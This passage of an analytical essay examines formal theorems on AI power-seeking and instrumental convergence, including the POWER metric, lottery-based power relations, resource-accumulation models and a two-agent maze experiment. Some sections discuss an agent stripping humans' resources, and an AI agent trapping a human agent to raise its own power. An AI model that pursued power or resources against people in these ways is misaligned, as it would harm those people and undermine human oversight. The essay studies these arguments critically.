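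A more realistic version of the tool example follows their approach. Suppose a robot has trained in x1 and x2 without a tool and learned that they are worth 0.8 and 0.5. It has never seen x3 or the tool, so the remaining rewards are still uniform draws. If the final states don't record the tool, only x3 is unknown, and crafting is better with probability 0.2. If the final states do record the tool, all three rooms with the tool are unknown, and the probability that at least one is worth more than 0.8 is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49. Training makes the estimate more informative, but counting the states with the tool separately still more than doubles it.

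Thorstad could fairly question the second figure, because a robot that has learned the value of x1 would probably expect x1 to be worth about the same when it is holding a tool. How an agent generalises from training determines which of the compatible goals it learns, and the assumption that they are all equally likely is only a placeholder for knowing how it generalises.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) avoids distributions over goals. It argues that if a goal requires an agent to keep running for some time, an earlier shutdown makes the agent less successful by that goal, however common such goals are. Similarly, a robot whose goal is to be in x3 needs the tool under every encoding. But *The Veto Variable* also concedes that the direction of an incentive, without its size, isn't enough to predict behaviour.

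### Comparing lotteries instead of states

Tarsney works with decision trees instead of MDPs. The modeller fixes a finite list of at least three final outcomes. Each position in a tree makes a set of lotteries available, one for every strategy the agent could follow from there, including strategies that involve tossing a coin. Power depends only on this set. Recording a tool, a log or a blog along the way therefore doesn't affect power unless it also changes the final outcomes or their probabilities.

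This approach also captures gains in reliability. Suppose the robot steers a cart down a slope towards a lab, a store or a yard. It ends up at the place it aims for with probability 0.6 and at each of the other two with probability 0.2. Better steering gear raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the others to 0.05 each. The robot can reach the same three places in the same number of steps with either gear, so neither reach nor k-step reach changes.

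The sets of lotteries do differ. With the new gear, the robot can reproduce its old chances from aiming for the lab by choosing its target at random: the lab with probability 0.647 and each of the others with probability 0.176. It can also do better. If the lab is worth 1, the store 0.5 and the yard 0, aiming for the lab has an expected value of 0.7 with the old gear and 0.925 with the new one.

POWER also rises, from 0.60 to 0.71 with uniform rewards. But the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't apply. They compare sets of visit distributions from deterministic policies, and relabelling the rooms can't turn chances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 into 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so neither gear's set contains a copy of the other's.

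To find out which positions agents would choose, Tarsney considers a random agent, which maximises expected utility but whose utility function is unknown. He assumes that the distribution of utility functions favours no outcome over another, rules out no range of utility functions, and gives probability zero to agents that value every outcome equally. He then defines four ways in which one position can offer more power than another.

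| Relation | When the first position has more power | What Tarsney proves about a random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery that the second offers, and some others | It is more likely to choose the first, but not certain to |
| Interiority | The second position's lotteries all lie strictly inside the first position's set | It chooses the first with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after a relabelling of the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose the first, but may not be more likely |
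| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after a relabelling of the outcomes | It is more likely to choose the first, but not certain to |

Inclusion works because an agent's favourite lottery from the smaller set is always in the larger one too. The larger set also contains some lottery that the smaller one lacks, and some range of utility functions ranks it above everything in the smaller set. A random agent's utility function has a positive chance of falling in that range. Otherwise the agent is indifferent between the two sets and, by Tarsney's rule for ties, chooses at random.

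The steering gear meets the stricter condition of interiority. Every old lottery gives each room a probability of at least 0.2, and the new gear allows probabilities as low as 0.05, so whatever its goal, the robot can shift a little more probability from a worse room to a better one. An agent with any preference among the rooms therefore strictly prefers the new gear. Tarsney points out that such an agent would also accept some risk to get it. With the values above, the robot should try to get the gear as long as the chance of ending up in the yard instead is below 24 per cent.

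Permuted inclusion is weaker, as one of Tarsney's examples shows. One position gives three outcomes chances of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If the first two outcomes are swapped in the first position, its lottery matches one of the second position's, and the second position has an extra lottery as well. But an agent prefers the first position whenever it values the first outcome above the second, which happens half the time. The extra lottery only helps agents that would have chosen the second position anyway. Permuted interiority rules out such cases by requiring extra lotteries in every direction.

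In the opening example, which of Tarsney's relations holds depends on whether the outcomes record the tool. If the outcomes are just the three rooms, crafting offers more power by inclusion, and a random agent crafts with probability 2/3, because a third of agents want x3 and half of the rest craft by chance. If "x1 with the tool" and "x1 without the tool" are different outcomes, only permuted inclusion holds, so Tarsney's general result no longer guarantees a majority. Fixing the outcomes first removes the effect of records kept along the way, but the modeller still has to choose the outcomes. The modeller must also choose whether a delay changes the outcome. If arriving late is a different outcome from arriving on time, crafting a tool that takes an hour to make no longer offers everything that was available without it.

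Tarsney's argument about information relies on inclusion, but he admits that inclusion and interiority are both hard to satisfy, since most real choices involve giving something up.

### Gains that cannot be ranked

Suppose the robot could replace its original steering gear with a barrier that can block any one room. The cart would then roll into each of the other two rooms with probability 1/2. This is the three-outcome case of the example Tarsney uses to prove Proposition 5.

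An easy-to-please agent might value two rooms at 1 and the third at 0. With the barrier it blocks the bad room and gets 1, compared with 0.8 from steering. A hard-to-please agent might value one room at 1 and the others at 0. It gets 0.6 from steering and only 0.5 with the barrier. Tarsney's assumptions allow some distributions that consist almost entirely of easy-to-please agents and others that consist almost entirely of hard-to-please ones, so they don't determine which option a random agent is likely to choose.

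Proposition 5 generalises this result. No ranking that covers every pair of positions can guarantee that a random agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position and equally likely to choose either when they tie. Tarsney considers one natural ranking, which scores a position by averaging, over every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability that the agent can give that set. The barrier scores 0.69 and the steering gear 0.65, but hard-to-please agents still choose the steering gear.

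A modeller who assumes a distribution over utilities can calculate how likely an agent is to prefer the barrier. An agent prefers the barrier if its middle outcome is more than a third of the way up from its worst to its best, which has probability 2/3 when utilities are independent and uniform. POWER is also higher for the barrier, at 0.625 compared with 0.60 for the original gear. These figures apply only to that distribution.

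Better steering reduces the disagreement. Under the same distribution, only 1/9 of agents prefer the barrier to the gear that succeeds nine times in ten, and only 1/99 prefer it to one that succeeds 99 times in 100. A perfect gear would give the robot what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent would do better with the barrier. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for such power and seeking power usually carries great risks.

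## Treating capability as a resource that produces more capability

The tools in the examples so far let the robot open doors, but none of them helps it make another tool. Many real gains in capability help produce further gains. A workshop can make the parts for a second workshop, and a company can rent out its first servers and buy more with the income. Modelling such gains requires tracking what the agent owns and what each action uses up and produces.

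Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a model around accounts of this kind in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Most power-seeking theorems build on the work of Turner and colleagues, and Thorstad names this model as the exception. The definitions and theorems below come from the two published models. The machine example, the treatment of skills and the other calculations without a named author are new.

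### Regions, resources and plans

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the world into a finite number of regions. Each region has a state, and its next state depends only on its current state and on what the agent does there. The agent also has a pool of resources. At each step it divides some or all of the pool among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. An action can use resources up, hand them back or produce new ones, so the accounts follow one rule:

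next pool = (current pool − resources allocated) + resources returned by the regions

Halting needs no resources, so the agent always has at least one action available.

A plan lists the actions and allocations for every step and ends with a halt in every region. It is feasible if the agent has the resources it allocates at each step. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region, adds these utilities and carries out a feasible plan with the highest total. There is no discount rate, so a slow plan is as good as a fast one that ends in the same state. The theorem applies to one agent with one utility function, not to a distribution over goals, so it doesn't rely on counting permuted rewards.

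### Why an agent acts where it has nothing to gain

If the agent assigns the same utility to every state a region could end in, its only possible reason to act there is to get resources for use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action null if it returns nothing except what the agent put in. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region, each of which hands back at least what the agent put in, and at least one of which produces something new. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from this one. Their main theorem (Theorem 2) states that every optimal plan includes a non-null action in the region if the agent is indifferent to it and can combine a cheap lunch there with a plan for the other regions, such that:

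- the cheap lunch uses only resources that the plan leaves free
- the cheap lunch produces the extra resources the plan needs, in time for each step
- the plan achieves a utility above u.

In the proof, the agent can combine the cheap lunch with the plan for the other regions and get more than u from those regions. If it takes only null actions in the region, it gains no resources there, so it gets at most u from the others. The region contributes the same utility in both cases, so a plan with only null actions there is never optimal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend the result to an agent that cares about the region. If its utility for the region varies by at most Δ, the plan for the other regions must achieve more than u + Δ.

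The "Bit Universe" illustrates the model with regions that are each a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently spoils it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region with two 0s and is indifferent to another region with two bits. Using only the first region, it has to burn one 0 to flip the other, for a utility of 1. If it burns both bits in the second region, it can flip both 0s, for a utility of 2. The theorem therefore applies, and every optimal plan takes energy from the second region.

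Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent would strip a region where humans live of its resources unless its goals gave it a reason not to. But their theorem guarantees only one non-null action, which could be very small. In the Bit Universe, the agent burns almost everything because it values each additional 1 as much as the last. An agent satisfied with a single 1 could burn one 0, flip the other and leave the second region alone. Thorstad makes a similar point about the argument from power-seeking as a whole, which has to establish both that agents would pursue power and how much they would pursue. Tarsney adds that theorems with such specific assumptions about regions and resources give limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

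### What happens to a capability after use

The resources in this model need not be physical. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest treating a technology as a resource that the agent needs in order to convert some resources into others. A furnace, for instance, would be an item in the pool that makes the action "turn ore into steel" available. The capability variable c then becomes part of the pool, and the modeller must decide what happens to each capability when the agent uses it.

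Prepaid computing time fits the published rules unchanged. The agent can divide a hundred hours among several regions, and each hour is gone once spent. Hours on a processor the agent owns are different, because the agent can't save idle hours for later. The model carries every unallocated resource over to the next step, so entering these hours as resources would let the agent store them. The modeller should enter the processor itself, as an item that becomes available again after each use.

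A hammer works the same way. It survives use but can be in only one region at a time, and the published rules already prevent the agent from allocating one item to two regions. If a tool wears out, each use can return a more worn version, so a drill that can make 100 more holes becomes one that can make 99. However, using the drill is then never part of a cheap lunch, because the agent doesn't get back exactly what it put in.

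A skill or a design differs more, because the agent doesn't use it up and can apply it in every region at once. The rule against sharing items forbids using it in several regions at once. Adding identical copies doesn't help, because the pool is a mathematical set, and adding the same item twice has no effect.

The modeller can get around this in two ways. The first is to give the agent one labelled copy of the skill for each region as soon as it learns the skill, and have every use return the copy. This stays within the published model, so the theorem applies unchanged. The second is to keep a separate list of what the agent knows, which it can use everywhere and never loses. The proof still works because it requires only that null actions bring in nothing new and that extra resources never remove an option.

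| Capability | After use | Usable in several regions at once | Change to the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid computing time | Gone | Yes, if divided | None |
| Processor or hammer | Comes back | No | None |
| Drill | Comes back more worn | No | One item for each stage of wear |
| Skill or design | Comes back | Yes | One copy per region, or a separate list |

Faster computation is still awkward to model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a setting where the agent can normally act only once every hundred turns, but more often if it acquires certain resources, though they call such solutions "somewhat ad hoc". Speed also makes no difference in their model unless a region changes while the agent waits or the modeller adds a deadline.

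### A machine that costs two units

Suppose an agent has 2 units of metal. It can use both units to build a machine, which takes one step to build and produces 1 unit in every later step. After T steps, the agent puts its metal in a warehouse, and its utility is the number of units there.

The agent ends up with 2 units if it keeps its metal and T − 1 units if it immediately builds one machine, where T is the number of steps. The two plans tie at three steps, and building yields more from four steps onwards.

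The agent can also use the machine's output to build more machines. It can build a second one in step 4 at the earliest, which yields a net gain of metal only if T is at least 7. A machine built in step s uses two units of metal and produces T − s units by the end, so it yields a net gain only if more than two steps remain. The best plan is to build as many machines as possible through step T − 3, then let the metal accumulate. Turner and colleagues mention turnpike theory, a branch of economics that studies how certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal.

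Under the published definition, running this machine counts as part of a cheap lunch, but building it does not. The definition requires every action to return what the agent put in, and building the machine uses up 2 units. However, Benson-Tilsen and Soares intend the term to cover actions that "pay for themselves", and give the example of solar panels, which take energy to produce but later give it back.

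The theorem is easy to repair by requiring directly that the combined plan be feasible, because the proof uses the cheap lunch only to show that the agent can carry out that plan. If the machine is in a region to which the agent is indifferent, then u = 2, and a plan that builds the machine gets T − 1. For T ≥ 4, every optimal plan includes a non-null action in that region. The deadline matters because without one the agent could wait until the machine had replaced the resources used to build it, however many there were.

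To put the same case into the reachability model, suppose that metal opens rooms instead of going into a warehouse. Entering room 1 takes 1 unit of metal, entering room 2 takes 2 units, and so on. By the end of T steps, the agent must settle in a room it has enough metal to enter. With independent uniform rewards for the rooms and γ = 1, an agent that can choose among n rooms has POWER n/(n + 1). The table compares agents that can build no machines, one machine, or as many as their metal allows.

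| Steps | Units: no machine | Units: one machine | Units: many machines | POWER: no machine | POWER: one machine | POWER: many machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 0.667 | 0.857 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 16 | 0.667 | 0.900 | 0.941 |
| 20 | 2 | 19 | 362 | 0.667 | 0.950 | 0.997 |

In both models, the machine starts to be beneficial at four steps, but the size of the benefit differs greatly. After 20 steps, an agent that reinvests has 19 times as much metal as an agent with one machine, but its POWER is only 5 per cent higher. Without a deadline, building the machine wouldn't raise POWER at γ = 1, as with the tool in the five-room example.

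### Why POWER levels off

Turner and colleagues prove an upper limit on POWER in Proposition 5.4:

POWER(s, γ) ≤ E[ highest reward of any state ]

POWER reaches this limit if the agent can get from s to any state in one step with certainty and can stay in every state. However capable the agent becomes, it can't do better than always being in the best state.

With uniform rewards, POWER approaches its limit of 1 early. Going from 10 reachable ends to 20 raises it from 0.909 to 0.952, and going from 20 to 40 raises it to 0.976. The distance from 1 is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of reachable ends, so each doubling of the agent's options roughly halves the small gap that remains. If an agent's options doubled every year, a graph of its POWER would look like growth that was slowing down.

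How soon POWER levels off depends on the rewards. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 rooms and each goal is to be in one particular room, with all rooms equally likely. With n rooms open to the agent, POWER is then n/1000. It doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 when the number of open rooms doubles from 10 to 20, and reaches its limit only when all 1,000 are open.

A modeller who prefers uniform rewards can undo the flattening by computing POWER/(1 − POWER), which equals n when γ = 1 and the agent can choose freely among its final states. For example, a POWER of 0.952 gives 0.952/0.048, or about 20. But this only recovers the number of final states that the modeller chose to list.

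An MDP with finitely many states also can't represent unlimited growth. If the agent spends all its metal on machines, the number of new machines in each step is half the number that were producing in the step before. In the long run, the number of machines therefore grows at each step by a factor x, where x² = x + 1/2, which gives x ≈ 1.37. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each unit of metal it consumes. Postponing consumption by one step gives it about 1.37 times as much metal, but the reward is discounted by γ. If γ is above 0.73, the agent always does better by postponing, so without a limit on machines it has no best plan. The modeller therefore has to set a limit, and the agent's optimal value then depends on it.

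### How fast a gain feeds on itself

The growth factor of 1.37 follows from assumptions about how many units a machine takes to build and how much it produces. Suppose each machine takes 2 more units than the one before, perhaps because the agent has to dig deeper for ore. The first machine still takes 2 units and is still worth building from four steps onwards, but an agent that always builds when it can has 6 machines after 20 steps, compared with 247 if every machine takes 2 units. If each machine instead reduced the units needed for the next, growth could be faster than in either case.

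These differences don't affect the conclusions of the theorems. The repaired version of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem requires only that the machine's output lets the agent do better elsewhere, which it does at T = 4 under all these prices. In the reachability model without a deadline, the agent can eventually reach the same rooms whether it ends up with 6 machines or 247. A modeller can therefore use either model to show that an agent has reason to improve itself, but not whether its improvement will level off or accelerate. That depends on how hard each further improvement is, which the modeller must learn from evidence about the technology.

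### Rivals who respond

Turner and colleagues give each MDP a single, fixed transition function. The function can include other agents if they follow fixed rules. If a guard always locks the lab when it sees a robot with the key, the modeller can write this into the row for "landing, key". A rival who works out a new response to the agent's plan is harder to include, because the transitions would depend on the agent's policy as well as on its current state and action.

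Suppose a tool increases the number of rooms a robot can settle in from two to three, which raises the robot's POWER from 2/3 to 3/4. A competitor then finds out about the tool and locks two of the three rooms, without knowing which one the robot wants. The robot's POWER falls to 1/2, less than it had without the tool. A transition table based on observations from before the competitor knew about the tool would still show a gain.

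Benson-Tilsen and Soares have the same difficulty, because they can include other agents only by assuming that their agent can predict what its actions will lead to in each region, whoever is there. They conclude that in occupied regions the agent will trade only as long as trade brings it more than taking the resources by force would.

One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, and who are so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has less because the others have it too. Tarsney thinks that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because one agent can then get its way only if the others can't prevent it.

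This differs from the question of whether agents can share a capability. Two robots can use the same lock pick design, and neither loses it when the other copies it. But if the lab has room for only one robot, they still compete for the lab.

### Two agents in a maze

Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, began an early project on POWER for several agents with the intuition that sufficiently advanced agents would fight over resources. Nobody had clearly formalised this intuition. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, tested a related idea experimentally. They placed two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, in a maze of 31 cells.

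They first trained the human agent on randomly drawn reward functions in a fixed environment. They then froze its policies and trained the AI agent against them, using independently drawn random reward functions. They chose this order because they assumed a powerful AI would learn so much faster than a human that the human's behaviour would seem fixed by comparison. For every pair of positions, they averaged the results over many pairs of reward functions to get a POWER value for each agent.

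Harris and Suo then calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER values. A negative correlation means that one agent tends to have low POWER when the other has high POWER. They ran the experiment with and without a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
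| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four cases, although the agents' goals were unrelated. The rule against sharing a cell weakened the correlation for short-sighted agents, because both agents lost options when adjacent and so both did better apart. In one adjacent position, the rule reduced the human agent's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640.

For far-sighted agents, the rule strengthened the correlation. The AI agent had its highest POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor, and the human agent's POWER was low there. Harris and Suo report that signs of this trap appeared fairly abruptly as they raised γ above 0.9, though they don't show the data.

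The results for agents that can share a cell depend on how Harris and Suo count states. Each of the 31 × 31 = 961 pairs of positions is a separate state with an independent reward, so an agent's reward in a given cell changes whenever the other agent moves, much as some agents' rewards in the earlier tool example depended on owning the tool. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, neither could affect the other's POWER without the rule, and the correlation would be exactly zero. With the rule, the human agent could still lose options in the dead end, but the AI agent would have much less reason to keep it there.

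Neither agent acquires a capability in these experiments. The closest thing to a gain is the rule that lets each agent block the other, and only the AI agent can adapt its policy to use it. The human agent keeps the policies it learned before the AI agent was trained, so the experiments don't cover an arms race in which each side responds to the other's gains.

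## Gains in the agent's own knowledge, skill and computation

The two agents in Harris and Suo's maze differed only in how they chose their moves. The basic theorems leave out such differences because reach and POWER are defined over every policy, including those the agent could never find. For example, a robot at a door locked by a keypad can "reach" the room behind it if some series of key presses opens the door, whether or not the robot knows the code. Calculations below without a named author are new.

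### POWER for an agent that cannot find the best policy

Turner and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix. They note that some policy has you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Their formal example is a small MDP with 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions, a number with ten billion zeros. From the start state, half of the actions lead to a left state and half to a right state. In the left state, half lead to terminal state s1 and half to s2. In the right state, one action leads to s3, one leads to s4, and all the others lead to s5.

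An agent that experiments at random will soon learn how to reach s1, s2 and s5, but it will almost certainly never find the two actions that lead to s3 and s4.

To describe such an agent, Turner and colleagues introduce a policy generator, pol. It takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, which is, informally, the best one the agent knows about. They then measure POWER with that policy in place of the optimal one. For γ between 0 and 1, their definition is equivalent to

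POWER_pol(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V_pol(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V_pol is the value the agent gets by following the policy that pol returns for R. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

Turner and colleagues consider three stages of learning. The agent first knows nothing and acts at random (pol₁), then knows everything except how to get to s3 and s4 (pol₂), and finally knows the whole environment and can solve it (pol₃). They express POWER_pol at the start state as the average of one draw from the reward distribution under pol₁, of the best of three draws under pol₂, and of the best of five under pol₃. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the figures are as follows.

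| Policy generator | Start | Left state | Right state |
|---|---|---|---|
| pol₁: acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| pol₂: can find s1, s2 and s5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| pol₃: can find all five | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

Learning reverses which of the two states gives the agent more power. The partly informed agent has more power on the left, by 2/3 to 1/2, because it can choose between two rooms there and knows only one on the right. Once fully informed, it has more power on the right, by 3/4 to 2/3. Its likely first move also switches from left to right, because the best final state it knows how to reach is on the left with probability 2/3 under pol₂, while the best of all five is on the right with probability 3/5 under pol₃. If the agent discovered only one of the two hidden actions, its power would be 2/3 on both sides.

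Ordinary POWER at the start stays at 5/6 throughout, so it does not reflect any of this learning. Turner and colleagues distinguish two ways a limited agent can gain power. It can improve pol, or it can seek POWER_pol within the environment by moving to a state where its present pol does better. Going left with pol₂ is a gain of the second kind. Going from pol₂ to pol₃ is a gain of the first kind, and the agent's state doesn't change. The proposal to treat a capability gain as a move to a better state therefore fits only gains of the second kind.

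The two kinds of gain depend on each other. In the earlier five-room example, the difference in POWER between having the tool and having lost the chance to get it is 1/6 for an optimal agent. The difference is zero for an agent that acts at random, whose POWER is 1/2 either way. It is also zero for an agent that can choose well between the two rooms that need no tool but doesn't know how to use the tool.

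Knowing about more possible policies does not always improve the policy an agent chooses. It cannot hurt an agent that always picks the best policy it knows, but it can hurt one that misjudges the new options. For example, suppose an agent that can choose between two rooms learns of a third and wrongly believes that the third has the highest possible reward. The agent will go there every time, and its average reward will fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

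### Recording what the agent believes

A modeller who wants to treat learning as a change of state can try to put pol back into the state, for example by recording the agent's beliefs. Each state becomes a pair (s, b), where b describes what the agent thinks its actions will do, and the transition probabilities follow from b.

Suppose the keypad has a four-digit code and each attempt takes one step. In the original model, the optimal policy enters the right code at once. In the model with beliefs, the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/10,000, and each failure rules out one code. If γ = 0.999, a reward in the room is worth 0.999 of its full value to a robot that knows the code and about 0.10, on average, to one that has to search. The model with beliefs treats learning the code like any other acquisition, and because finding the code is slow, learning it can raise POWER by a large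 amount. Reach still doesn't grow, since the robot could have found the code by trying.

This also deals with the lottery ticket. The best policy given the agent's beliefs may still buy one, but the policy's value reflects only a small chance of winning.

Including the agent's knowledge in the state can greatly increase the number of states. If the robot tries the codes in a fixed order, the modeller only has to count its failures, which takes about 10,000 values. Modelling an agent that doesn't know what its actions do takes many more. Suppose a world has five states and two actions, each action always has the same result in a given state, and the agent starts without knowing any of the results. For each of the ten pairs of state and action, the agent either knows which of the five states comes next or doesn't know, so there are up to 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 states of knowledge. Combined with the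 agent's five possible positions, that makes about 302 million states. If the results are random, the agent has beliefs about probabilities, which can take infinitely many values, but the theorems require a finite set of states.

A second difficulty also arose with the tool in the final rooms. If "in the lab after 12 failures" and "in the lab after 13 failures" are different states with independent rewards, the model includes agents whose reward depends on how much they learned on the way. To avoid this, the modeller has to tie those rewards together, but then rewards can no longer be reassigned freely among states, as the theorems require.

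Modelling the agent's beliefs also fails to capture gains in computation. An optimal agent in this model makes perfect use of whatever it believes without having to work anything out, so a faster processor still doesn't help it.

### Recording the agent's code and memory

The other way is to include in the state the program that the agent runs and everything in its memory. This covers knowledge, skill and computation together, because all three are stored there. It also makes the state space far larger, since a memory of one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, roughly 10²⁴⁰⁸, and each must be paired with each state of the world.

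The modeller could record only the policy the program carries out. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, count mⁿ memoryless deterministic policies for n states and m actions. The five-state building therefore has 32 policies and 160 pairs of policy and position, which is manageable, but 100 states and four actions give about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ policies. To record pol itself, the modeller needs a policy for every goal, so with even three possible goals in the five-state building, pol has 32³ = 32,768 possible values.

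A more serious problem than size arises if the recorded program determines the agent's actions. The agent then has no choices, and only one trajectory is possible from each state. With independent uniform rewards, every state has POWER 1/2, so a highly capable program gets the same score as a broken one.

To restore a choice, the modeller can let the agent decide when to think and what to think about. Suppose a robot has a large supply of possible plans. Each plan's value is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, working it out takes one step, and γ = 0.99. The robot can carry out any plan it has already examined. Let v be the value of continuing to examine plans. The average of the higher of v and a new uniform draw is (1 + v²)/2, so under the best rule

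v = 0.99 × (1 + v²)/2

which gives v ≈ 0.868. The robot should stop as soon as it finds a plan worth at least that much.

But the robot also needs to work out this rule. A simpler habit is to examine nine plans and take the best, which is worth 0.99⁹ × 9/10 ≈ 0.822. If working out the better rule takes six steps or more, the robot does better to keep the habit. It can only find that out by comparing the two, which also takes steps. The modeller can add "work out the rule" as an action, and then "decide whether to work out the rule", but each addition multiplies the number of states and always leaves another level of planning outside the model.

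The modeller has to stop at some top level and treat computation there as taking no time. An improvement at that level has no effect in the model, for the same reason that faster planning had no effect in the original MDP. This is acceptable for some agents. If a fixed scheduler divides an agent's time between thinking and acting, and no upgrade changes the scheduler, the modeller can include everything below the scheduler in the state.

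### Free information and what it adds

Tarsney's argument that information gives an agent more power does without most of this apparatus and uses only the lotteries that the agent can bring about. He represents learning as a chance event, with one branch for each thing the agent might find out. If the agent ignores what it learns and takes the same action on every branch, the results average out to its old lottery. Tarsney relates this to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

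Suppose a robot can go through one of two doors. The lab is behind the left door with probability 0.7 and otherwise behind the right, and the store is behind the other door. The robot reaches the lab with probability 0.7 by going left, 0.3 by going right, and something in between by tossing a coin. A sign now shows where the lab is, and is correct nine times out of ten.

| Strategy | Chance of the lab | Chance of the store |
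|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Always go right | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Follow the sign | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Do the opposite | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first two rows are the old options, and the last two are new. The sign reads "left" with probability 0.66 and "right" with probability 0.34. The lab is on the left with probability 0.955 in the first case and 0.206 in the second. A robot that ignores the sign and goes left therefore finds the lab with probability 0.66 × 0.955 + 0.34 × 0.206 = 0.7, as before. Reach is the same with or without the sign, since the robot could always end up in either room.

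Information does not always expand what an agent can achieve. If the sign were correct only six times out of ten, the robot would reach the lab with probability 0.6 by following it and 0.4 by doing the opposite. The robot could already achieve both probabilities by tossing a coin with the right odds, so its set of lotteries would stay the same.

Tarsney admits that information is almost never free. Suppose the robot wants only the lab, γ = 0.99, and walking to the accurate sign delays its arrival. The detour is worthwhile if it takes at most 25 steps. If the robot values the store at 0.9 and the lab at 1, the limit is two steps. If the robot also has a 5 per cent chance of falling into the yard on the way to the sign, it can no longer obtain the lottery that gives the lab with probability 0.7 and the store with probability 0.3. The new set of lotteries therefore doesn't include the old set,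 even though a robot that wants the lab still does better by going to the sign, since it then reaches the lab with probability 0.855 rather than 0.7.

Tarsney extends the argument to cognitive improvements, but it fits some better than others. To apply it to pure calculation, the modeller has to treat the answer to a sum as a chance event. If the lab is on the left whenever the thousandth digit of π is even, a robot that hasn't calculated the digit might give each door a probability of one half. The numbers then work as they do for the sign. But the definition of π settles the digit, so a perfect reasoner would never be uncertain about it. To give computation a value, the modeller therefore has to give up part of the ideal of rationality that the argument starts from.

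### Actions the agent has never thought of

The robot in front of the sign knows what it might learn, but an agent can also be unaware that an action exists, as when someone who has never seen a sliding door keeps pushing it. In 2010, Halpern, Rong and Saxena proposed a model for such agents, the MDP with unawareness. The agent knows only some of its actions, including an explore action that may reveal a new one. Whether it can learn to act almost optimally depends on how its chance of discovering a new action changes as it keeps exploring without success.

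Suppose an agent lacks one useful action, and its t-th attempt to find that action succeeds with probability D(t) if all earlier attempts have failed. When every D(t) is below 1, the agent eventually finds the action with probability 1 if and only if the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + ... is infinite.

Suppose an agent is exploring to find an action it does not know about, and D(t) is its chance of finding the action on attempt t if all earlier attempts have failed. If D(t) = 1/(t + 1), the sum of D(t) over all attempts is infinite. The chance of failing T times in a row is 1/(T + 1), which is 1 per cent after 99 attempts and keeps falling towards zero. If D(t) = 1/(t + 1)², the sum is finite, and the agent has a 50 per cent chance of never finding the action, however long it explores. It then cannot be sure of coming close to the best possible performance if that performance depends on the missing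 action.

Eventual success can still take too long to matter. In the example with the enormous action set, an agent that keeps trying random actions in the right state has the same tiny chance of reaching s3 or s4 on each attempt. These chances sum to infinity, so the agent will eventually succeed, but the average number of attempts is half the total number of actions.

A modeller can include the agent's set of known actions in the state as a capability variable, so that exploring can add new actions to the set. The modeller then has a complete MDP, but the agent could not plan with it, because working out whether exploring is worthwhile would require the rewards and effects of actions it has not yet discovered. A realistic agent has to guess the value of discoveries in general, perhaps from how useful its past ones were.

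### Power-seeking by agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli's results on retargetable decision procedures, whose choices change when someone rearranges their parameters, also apply to some agents of limited skill. Turner and Tadepalli prove, for instance, that the results cover a simple learner that tries five opening moves in a game, estimates their rewards and then settles on one. Among all the rearrangements of any reward setting (its orbit), at least four times as many favour the other four moves as favour the move of going down.

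Their main illustration is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They ask whether a trained agent will leave the first room. If the agent could search every possible series of moves up to step 1,000, they can answer this by counting the possible final screens. Many more of these screens require leaving the room than staying, because leaving gives access to more rooms, inventories and scores. If 50 times as many screens require leaving, then in every orbit at least 50 times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying.

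Real training processes cannot search that far. Turner and Tadepalli therefore consider rewards that depend only on the items the player holds at the end, and compare three levels of skill:

- DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, is too poor at exploring to train an agent that leaves the first room. No choice of item rewards changes this, so the process isn't retargetable and the theorem does not apply.
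- A better algorithm might explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. In the first room the agent can get only a key. If each item has a different positive reward, an agent that stays for the key must value it above the sword, and swapping the two rewards makes it leave.
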